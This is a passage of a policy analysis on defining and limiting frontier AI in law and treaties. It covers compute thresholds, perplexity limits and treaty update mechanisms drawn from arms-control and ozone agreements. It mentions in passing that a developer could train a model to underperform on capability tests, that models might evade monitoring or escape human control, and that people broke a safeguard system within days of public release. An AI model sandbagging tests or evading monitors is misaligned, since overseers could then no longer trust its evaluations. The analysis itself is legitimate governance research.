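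Governments also knew little in 2023 about what safety measures would cost or which would work. In the model of Kotowski and colleagues, a standard is the better choice under such ignorance if it is easy to adjust later. Some AI is easy to adjust later. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it within hours. But it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and an army that has built its plans around autonomous weapons will not easily give them up. The argument for deciding later is therefore much weaker for downloadable models and autonomous weapons than for a hosted chatbot.

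The opposing argument is that open terms shift power to whoever has the most information, usually the strongest developers and states. Only a few companies can build the most advanced models, so they resemble the single large bank in Kotowski and colleagues' paper more than the many small ones. Each can influence the standard by acting first, because a release that becomes the norm shifts the baseline for any competitor that uses a test like Meta's.

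Not every open term helps large companies. The moving definition of frontier AI places the Seoul duties on the leading companies and spares developers some distance behind them. This helps small companies, but not the people harmed by their models. The leaders benefit from terms that determine how much they must do, such as "intolerable", because they write those thresholds themselves. The classified testing threshold favours them most clearly, since a smaller company may be unable to find out what it is.

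Companies would still have had influence if the wording had been precise. A company with the best engineers can lobby for a definition that suits its next product, as the Soviet Union secured a definition of "heavy" that allowed the missile it had already built. But once such a definition is public, competitors can at least see whom it favours and argue for changing it.

Among states, undefined terms favor the two countries with the strongest models. The incident channel is bilateral, and nothing in the published statements entitles a third country to a warning about an American or Chinese model that is disrupting its hospitals. Other governments can interpret "serious" as they like, but they have no frontier incidents to report and no place in the channel. The Council of Europe's convention at least gives a small state a seat in the conference of the parties, once that body is established.

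The speed at which AI is changing explains some of these gaps better than others. It is a good reason not to list model types, and a fair reason to leave "intolerable" undefined for a year or two while researchers develop better tests. It does not explain why the two governments have not announced who will answer when the other side sends a warning, or published a shared sentence about military action. They could do both without forecasting what AI will be able to do, but each government would have to give up some freedom to interpret its promise alone.

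## Can a number define advanced AI in an agreement?

Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have partly replaced loose terms such as "frontier AI" with compute thresholds, which are legal lines set at a specific amount of computing used to train a model. A developer can estimate that amount before training starts, and it leaves less to argue about than "highly capable". But governments care about what a model can do, and a given amount of computing now produces a much more capable model than it did when they chose their thresholds.

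### How to count training compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the usual estimate:

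**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the result is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice, would take about 950 years to do this, while ten thousand of them would take five weeks.

The estimate depends on which parameters one counts. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model used 20 billion of its 200 billion, the same training would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth as much. An agreement therefore needs rules for counting operations, just as the Washington Naval Treaty needed a rule for weighing ships.

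### Lines in law and in a draft treaty

Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments use compute as a proxy for dangerous capabilities because developers often discover these capabilities only after training a model or even after releasing it. When he wrote, 10²⁶ FLOP was emerging as the standard threshold. President Biden had used it in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

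The EU AI Act combines an open test with a number. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition is close to the Bletchley Declaration's description of frontier AI and raises the same questions. The act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can try to show that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below this threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

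California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI transparency, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It does not add an open-ended test to this threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. A state department must advise on updating the definitions by January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can change them.

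New York's RAISE Act originally relied on the cost of computing as well as the number of operations. Amendments agreed when the governor signed it in December 2025 brought it close to California's law, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a revenue test. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

Scher and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose much lower limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text.

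| Text | Line (FLOP) | Effect of crossing it | Who may move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of high-impact capabilities | Commission, subject to objection |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and safety duties | Legislature |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Transparency and safety duties | Legislature |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for post-training | Ban | The treaty's technical body |

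The model in the worked example would fall just above the EU's threshold and well below the two American ones. It would be twelve times the draft treaty's limit, so the treaty would make it illegal. The thresholds differ so much partly because the three laws impose duties on developers who train larger models, while the draft treaty is meant to stop developers from training them.

### Better models from the same computing

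Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The compute needed would fall below the EU's threshold after about fifteen months and below the draft treaty's ban after about two and a half years.

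Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts the efficiency gain at around 400 percent a year. If that means the capability needs one-fifth as much compute each year, the compute required will fall to the EU's threshold after seventeen months instead of fifteen. The exact rate matters little for a treaty that takes years to negotiate.

Some of the strongest models may already fall below the American compute thresholds. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and often far less. These include models that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). His figure covers a single training run, whereas California also counts later modifications, so some of these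 models may still exceed the threshold in total. Any that do not are outside the state's definition of a frontier model, however capable they are. Their developer may still have duties because of another, larger model, but the requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to them.

A fixed compute threshold can also become over-inclusive. As chips become cheaper, smaller companies can afford to cross it, and Ball warns that the law may then cover firms that lack the means to comply. Over time, the threshold can cover a small company's inefficient model while missing a leading company's efficient one.

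### Computing that a threshold misses

Developers can make a model much more capable after the main training run. One way is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as solving problems or writing code and receives rewards for good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of overall capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

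California's law and the EU AI Act both count this later training, but the total compute can still understate how much it improves a model. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the main run and 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total of 9 × 10²⁵ is still below California's threshold, although the second stage may have improved the model more than the first. Ball notes that many thresholds written before reasoning models appeared would not have covered them. One way to address this is to set a separate limit on post-training, as the draft treaty does.

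A trained model can also do better if it is given more time for each question. A training threshold doesn't count the operations the model performs while answering, even though the same model may be harmless when run on a laptop and dangerous when run in a data centre.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, creates a different gap. Suppose a large model with a trillion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens of text, and a developer uses them to train a small model with 20 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the draft treaty's threshold for a ban. But writing the text took the large model about two operations per parameter per token, or 10²⁵ FLOP in all. If that computation counts toward the small model's total, the small model is above the EU's line.

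The preamble to the EU AI Act counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Either rule is hard to apply when a developer has obtained another company's outputs without permission, because the developer has a strong reason to hide where the text came from.

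### Money, companies and capabilities

Revenue is easier to check than compute, since companies already report it to tax authorities and often to investors. A revenue test also spares small developers that could not afford to comply. But revenue is a poor test for a treaty because it would exempt any well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, such as a military one, no matter how powerful its models are.

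A threshold based on spending on computing would cover such a laboratory, but the amount needed to reach a given capability falls as chips and methods improve, so the threshold would become outdated in much the same way as one set in FLOP. Governments would also have to agree on how to value chips that a company or an army already owns.

Ball would regulate the company instead of the model. Developers now update models almost weekly, which makes it hard to tell when one model ends and another begins. A rule for companies could also cover a developer's security and research practices and the models it uses only internally. But drafters would still have to define which companies the rule covers, using either another number or another open term.

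A relative test avoids a fixed number. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines frontier systems as general-purpose ones whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. This provides the margin that the Bletchley and Seoul texts lack, and the threshold moves without renegotiation. But applying the test requires a trusted measure of performance.

The most direct approach is to define advanced AI by a level of capability. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index on which GPT-5, the leading model of August 2025, scores 150. If governments had set a limit of 160 that month, GPT-5.5 Pro would have crossed it in less than nine months with a score of 161.7. Its developer could still have argued that the model was under the limit, because the margin of error ran from about 159 to 165.

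Scores on METR's measure have risen even faster. A model's "time horizon" is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this is doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours. If a treaty set its limit at ten times that, or 270 hours, models would at that rate cross it after 3.3 doublings, or twelve months. A treaty can easily take longer than that to enter into force, as the Council of Europe's AI convention shows.

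However, a capability threshold remains meaningful after models cross it. A model that can complete a 270-hour task can do so however much compute was used to train it, whereas the capabilities of models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP change every year. Once every developer has passed a capability threshold, it can no longer single out the leading ones, but it can still be used to require safeguards for a dangerous ability, however many models have that ability.

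Capability tests can't be run until the developer has trained at least part of the model, and by then someone could steal it. Testers can also miss an ability that users later bring out with better instructions, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the test.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure that falls between compute and capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 50 percent has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. At 25 percent the perplexity is 4, and perfect prediction would give 1, so a lower score is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity,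 which they also call pretraining loss (pretraining is the main training run on text).

Perplexity avoids one weakness of a compute threshold, which does not reflect gains in training efficiency. If a developer finds a more efficient way to train, the model predicts text better and its perplexity falls, even if the number of operations stays the same.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He also published OpenAI's own scores for the first time. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to less than 0.8 for the newest models, and that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

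Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published a post backing perplexity as the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They want to limit how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post did not specify a first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The perplexity scale also has no point marked as human level, so someone would have to decide which score corresponds to a given distance above human ability.

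That decision would be hard to make in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

A fixed number can also become outdated quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A limit set 0.05 below the current score would have lasted more than two years at the old rate but would last about four months at the new one.

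These figures come from a test on OpenAI's own code, and the company admits that the sample is small. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden acceleration is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Scores also depend on how a developer divides text into tokens and on what it trained the model to read, so one company's 0.8 may not be comparable to another's. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider this a minor problem because a third party could test every company's models on the same text.

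### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the proposal, publishes Anthropic's own loss figures and offers to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), summarizes these drawbacks.

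Perplexity does not measure the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 did before its reinforcement learning, but GPT-4.5 scores 137 on Anthropic's capability index and o3 scores 149. A perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

Developers could also worsen a model's score while barely reducing its capability. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every word containing that letter a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but subtler ones may be hard to tell from ordinary research. For instance, training models to predict several tokens at once may worsen their score, but a company could have good reasons to do it.

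Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic's models practise tasks in thousands of environments, and the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

The first objection is well supported. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved enormously. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have restrained very little of that progress. It would restrain more now, because pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3. Even so, Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that developers could already build a superhuman AI researcher from existing pretrained models through post-training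 alone.

They would still like companies to adopt the limit if a reasonable third party adjudicated it. They think its incompleteness is a reason to add other measures, and that the rules could improve as people found ways around them. They worry more that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force, so capabilities could jump if it were lifted or a company broke it.

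Their answer deals better with Kaplan's first two objections than with his third. An incomplete limit does no harm if developers otherwise carry on as before, but it can if it pushes them towards more dangerous work, much as limits on battleships led navies to build cruisers. Whether that would happen depends on how much reinforcement learning the limit would cause companies to do beyond what they already plan, which nobody outside the companies knows.

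Kaplan wants developers to track three things besides loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what governments fear but more open to interpretation. Two honest laboratories could disagree about how much of a discovery to credit to an AI system, but they should get nearly the same perplexity if they test the same model on the same text.

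### What numbers still do well

A compute threshold can alert regulators to a model before it exists, which no capability test can do. Developers plan large training runs months ahead and know roughly how many operations each will take. The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the Act's compute threshold or learning that it will.

Outsiders can also check a large training run, at least in part, because it needs thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. Belfield pointed out that only one to three companies control many of the steps in making those chips, while each of the nuclear-related goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He expected that regulators would need to watch only five to ten companies. But he warned that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if training methods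 became far more efficient or developers could spread a run across many sites.

The first of those conditions has largely been met, and it makes checking harder. A lower compute threshold requires much more intrusive inspection than a higher one. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 100,000 chips for about a month, while a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 1,000 for the same time. This is why Scher and colleagues would also require governments to register groups of chips equivalent to as few as sixteen H100s.

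Numbers also leave less room for self-serving interpretations. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments decide for themselves which risks are "intolerable". A developer covered by a compute threshold can dispute how to count synthetic data or failed experiments, but once the agreement settles those points, two auditors with the same records should reach almost the same total. To conceal part of a run, the developer would have to falsify records, which is riskier than choosing a convenient interpretation.

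Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, describe thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools". They recommend that policymakers be able to change both the measure a threshold uses and its value. California's yearly review allows for both, though the legislature has to act on the review's advice.

How much an outdated number matters depends on what it triggers. If a harmless model crosses a line that only triggers reporting and testing, the developer spends some time on unnecessary tests and paperwork. Under a ban, the same mistake would stop useful research. If a dangerous model stays below the line, a developer in California could argue that the law does not treat it as a frontier model. In the EU, a developer that had used only 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could not rely on that argument, because the Commission can still find that the model has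 high-impact capabilities.

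## How can a text join firm rules with room for later judgment?

The EU AI Act can combine an exact number with an open test because the European Commission has authority to apply the test and change the number. States rarely give an international body that much power over them. In arms control and environmental treaties, they have instead used general bans with lists, framework treaties with later protocols, adjustment by vote, and private commissions. These designs differ mainly in who can update the commitment and what happens when the parties can't agree on an update.

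### Bans that depend on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bars its parties from developing, producing or keeping biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A vaccine laboratory can justify a few grams of a dangerous bacterium, but several tonnes would be very hard to justify. Because the convention does not list the organisms it covers, this test also applies to organisms that nobody had created in 1972, so the parties have not needed to amend it.

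But nobody has authority to apply the test. The convention has no inspectors, and talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The Soviet Union, one of the original parties, ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of the convention, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that none of the 189 parties has withdrawn. That is weak evidence of success, because a government can run a forbidden programme, deny it and stay in the treaty.

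The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 adds lists of chemicals to a similar test. Under the definition published by the OPCW, the organization that carries out the convention, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

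The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals subject to declaration and inspection. A gap in the schedules, such as the absence of Novichok agents before 2020, weakens inspection but does not make any weapon legal.

Inspectors need the lists because they cannot observe a purpose. But routine inspection starts from what governments declare. *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria that the former government had never declared.

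### Adding Novichok agents to the schedules

Western governments knew about the Soviet Union's Novichok nerve agents by the 1990s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that these governments kept the agents out of the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations to protect their intelligence sources and avoid publicizing a new kind of weapon. A general ban lets governments outlaw a weapon without describing it.

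Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV Amendments*, one negative vote defeats an ordinary amendment, but the schedules of chemicals can be changed through an easier procedure, which governments used after the 2018 Novichok attack in England. A proposed change goes first to the OPCW's Executive Council. If the Council recommends it, the change is approved unless a party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the conference of all the parties decides, and it can do so by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change normally binds every party after 180 days, without new ratifications.

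The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition in October 2018, and Russia made a rival proposal in November. The Council recommended only the first. Russia used its right to object in April 2019. It later dropped the most disputed of the five items in its proposal, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records the objection without naming the objector. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, almost 20 months after the first proposal.

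Russia could have defeated the proposal under the amendment procedure, whereas the schedule procedure allowed it to delay and bargain. The final package included a class of chemicals that the United States had studied as weapons during the Cold War, though they had nothing to do with the attack. Delay can also help a government avoid scrutiny. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the institute where, according to former Soviet scientists, Novichok agents originated. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that Russia would not have to declare the site if it finished the demolition before the additions took effect.

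The two proposals also differed in how many chemicals their lists covered. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, calculates that the American, Canadian and Dutch text covered about 300 billion possible molecules, because it described whole families. Russia's version of the same two families covered seven molecules. Describing a family closes more loopholes, but a customs officer untrained in chemistry can't easily tell whether a substance belongs to it. Alvira (2022), in *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control*, reports that Costanzi and Koblentz have since called for a searchable database to solve this problem.

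About ten weeks after the longer list took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was not on it. The general ban covered the agent, but Russia could resist most of the pressure it faced. According to Kelle, an OPCW team was ready to visit but never went. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states put formal questions to Russia, which replied with a long set of documents that did not answer them.

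A different problem is whether a majority can settle the meaning of the convention's open terms. One purpose the convention permits is "law enforcement". In 2002 Russian forces used an aerosol that acts on the nervous system to end a siege in a Moscow theatre, killing 125 people. In December 2021 the conference adopted an understanding that the convention does not permit such aerosols for law enforcement. According to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*, 85 states voted for it, 10, including China and Russia, voted against, and 33 abstained. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted Russia's envoy as objecting that the decision ran counter to the convention and did not specify which of about 10,000 substances it covered.

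The vote easily passed the two-thirds mark because abstentions do not count. But it is hardly an agreement between the parties on what the treaty means, since two of the most powerful parties rejected it. By contrast, all three NAFTA governments supported their 2001 notes on investor protection.

### A framework first, numbers later

Governments that agree on a problem but not on a remedy can sign a framework treaty and leave numerical limits to later protocols, as they did with the Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

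Each protocol needs its own ratifications, so every state keeps control over what binds it. This control is also the design's weakness, because a government can join the framework, take part in its meetings and decline the protocol, as the United States did when it joined the climate convention and rejected Kyoto. Until a protocol exists, no state is required to make any reductions.

The ozone negotiators needed only two years partly because conditions favoured them. Scientists announced the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, two months after governments adopted the convention. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest could expect to sell the substitutes. A framework treaty that lacks these advantages may go many years without a strong protocol.

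### Changing the numbers by vote

The Montreal Protocol's drafters expected their first schedule to become outdated, so they let the parties tighten it without amending the treaty. Article 2 allows "adjustments" to the amount and timing of reductions in chemicals the protocol already controls. The text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry, requires six months' notice of a proposal, and the parties must try to reach consensus. If they failed, the original rule, as published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, allowed a two-thirds majority to decide, provided it represented at least half of total consumption. An adjustment binds all parties, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after they receive formal notice.

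The consumption test gave the most influence to the countries that used the most chemicals. A 1990 amendment replaced it with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among all other countries, so neither group could outvote the other.

The parties used this power quickly. In 1990 they replaced the planned halving of industrialized countries' consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* notes that the 1992 adjustments bound every party.

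In practice the parties have made their adjustments by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have helped, because a government that can't veto a decision has more reason to negotiate over it. But the parties may have agreed only because most of them wanted the same thing, in which case the voting rule has never really been tested. Abbott and colleagues add that the parties developed a procedure for handling non-compliance, which seems to have influenced behaviour although it stops short of binding dispute settlement.

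Adjustment cannot add a new chemical. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which manufacturers adopted as substitutes, do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Controlling them therefore required an ordinary amendment, agreed at Kigali in 2016, which binds only the states that ratify it. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties have met their first targets, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

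The protocol's definitions are also harder to change than its dates. Its definition of "production" excludes chemicals that a factory uses up in making other products. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that some CFCs used this way are reaching the atmosphere in larger amounts than expected. Even so, the ozone treaties have the best record of the designs considered here. In its handbook on the Vienna Convention (2018), the UN expected the ozone layer to recover by about the middle of this century.

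### Settling questions in private

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to handle questions about their treaties on missiles and missile defence. Each government appointed a commissioner, and the two delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year. They kept their discussions private unless both sides agreed to publish.

Privacy helped because a government could change its behaviour without admitting a violation. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence observed a Soviet air-defence radar tracking long-range missiles during tests. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", a phrase it did not define. The United States raised the matter in the commission in 1975. The Soviet delegation denied any violation, and the tracking stopped soon afterwards. In 1978 the two sides agreed on a fuller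 explanation of the phrase. The Soviet Union also complained about shelters that hid American missile silos from its satellites, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

These problems were easy to fix, but the commission could not settle a dispute over a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. American satellites found the huge radar under construction in 1983, though the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory. Moscow insisted for years that this one was for tracking objects in space. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation in 1989, when his government was trying to improve relations with Washington.

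Either government could block an answer in the commission, as happened over "heavy" missiles. Because of the secrecy, American critics could not see what the commissioners had settled, and some suspected them of excusing violations to protect the treaties.

### Finke's proposal for an AI limit

Finke applies several of these ideas to a limit on the computing power used to train AI models. Assuming that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement, Finke asks when they should raise the limit. None of the older treaties in Finke's survey specifies conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose.

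Ideally, a condition would be both accurate (met only once the risks are under control) and verifiable (nobody could doubt whether it had been met). Finke finds that these qualities generally conflict, and grades several options on each.

| Condition for raising or ending the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in safety research and society's resilience | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High |
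| A global AI development project | Medium | High |
| No condition at all | Medium | High |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low |
| Conditions that a new body writes later | Not graded | Not graded |

One of Finke's examples shows that a clear test can mislead. Developers built a system to block harmful answers and paid testers to attack it. In about 3,000 hours, no tester defeated it on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a version to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that raised the limit after the first test would have been wrong to do so, even though its condition was verifiable.

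Finke ranks accuracy first, national sovereignty second and verifiability third. That order is hard to reconcile with the scenario, in which signatories cannot physically stop each other and comply mainly to protect their reputations. A government's reputation suffers only if others can tell it broke its promise, so verifiability should probably rank higher.

The recommended agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. These conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it.

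Like the Vienna Convention, the plan leaves difficult decisions until governments know more, but it improves on that model by imposing a restriction from the start. Its weakest point is how it handles deadlock.

| Design | Who can update it | Can an update bind a party that opposes it? | If the parties deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons ban | All parties, by consensus | No | The ban continues, without inspectors |
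| Chemical weapons schedules | The conference, by two-thirds if necessary | Yes | The ban and the old schedules continue |
| Framework with protocols | States that ratify each protocol | No | Only the general duties continue |
| Ozone adjustments | Meeting of the parties, by special majorities | Yes | The old reductions continue |
| Standing Consultative Commission | Both governments together | No | Each side keeps its own reading |
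| Finke's AI agreement | The parties, on the new body's proposal | No | The limit appears to lapse |

A government that wanted to resume large training runs could reject every draft for five years and then refuse an extension. Finke acknowledges that AI companies that expected the limit to lapse could prepare for that date. The parties could instead keep the limit in force until they replaced it, as the ozone treaties do with their reductions. But then the most cautious government could keep the limit in place forever, and others might refuse to sign, or might sign and later use the withdrawal clause.

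Finke suggests that agreement among a designated subset of the parties could be enough, but choosing the subset is difficult. NATO has 32 members, so under a simple two-thirds rule they could outvote China on everything, which China would hardly accept. Requiring separate majorities, as for ozone adjustments, would protect China but also give it a veto. If the United States also insisted on a veto, the arrangement would be close to the Standing Consultative Commission, but with more governments.

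The speed of AI progress is a more serious problem. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which would be almost 7,800-fold in five years. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would then allow a model as capable as one that would have needed 7.8 × 10²⁷ when the agreement began. The limit might slow this progress by leaving researchers less computing for experiments, but probably not enough for a fixed limit to remain effective. To hold capabilities steady, the new body would have to lower the limit repeatedly, whereas Finke's plan addresses when to raise it.

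The older procedures are also slow by this standard. An ozone adjustment takes about a year from notice to entry into force, and the computing needed would fall sixfold in that time. It would fall about twentyfold in the time it took to add Novichok agents to the schedules. A private commission can act within weeks, but only if both governments want it to.

### An illustrative clause

The illustrative clause below, which no government has proposed, borrows a general test from the weapons conventions and binding adjustments from the ozone treaties. Its catch-all depends on what an AI model can do rather than on the developer's purpose, because a developer with peaceful intentions can still build a dangerous model.

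> 1. Each party shall ensure that nobody under its jurisdiction releases a controlled model, or uses one except for testing, until independent testers confirm that it has the safeguards in the Annex.
> 2. A controlled model is:
>    (a) any AI model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, counted under the Annex; or
>    (b) any other AI model that could give substantial help in causing mass deaths, or could escape human control.
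> 3. A Technical Commission shall review the number in paragraph 2(a) and the Annex every three months. It may change them by a two-thirds vote that includes the two parties with the most AI computing capacity. A change binds every party after 30 days. Until then, the existing text applies.
> 4. If parties disagree about whether paragraph 2(b) covers a model, the Commission shall decide by simple majority within 30 days. Paragraph 1 applies to the model in the meantime.

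The number could become outdated or miss relevant computing, as can happen with distillation, so the counting rules in the Annex would matter as much as the number. The number would also cover some harmless models, but their developers would face tests, not a ban.

The catch-all could fail because "substantial" is vague and because the developer usually knows the most about the model. A company that suspects a problem has a reason not to look for it, and a military laboratory might never tell anyone that its model exists. Testers can miss a dangerous ability, as they missed ways around the system in Finke's example. A government could also abuse paragraph 4 by disputing a foreign competitor's model just to delay its release for a month.

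The Commission could fail in several ways. Its experts would need knowledge that few people outside the leading companies have, so those companies could influence the tests. The two strongest countries could each veto changes to the number, while smaller parties would have to accept changes they had voted against. Thirty days is too short for most parliaments to debate a change. A legislature that objects to giving away this power might refuse to ratify the treaty, and a party that lost an important vote might leave it.

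If vetoes deadlocked the Commission, the threshold would stay at 10²⁵ while models improved. The drafters could add a default rule that lowers the threshold by about 36 percent each quarter, or sixfold over a year, unless the Commission votes otherwise. A government that wanted a looser limit would then have to negotiate for it instead of waiting. But if efficiency gains slowed, the falling threshold would cover more and more harmless models, and the same vetoes could prevent the Commission from stopping it.
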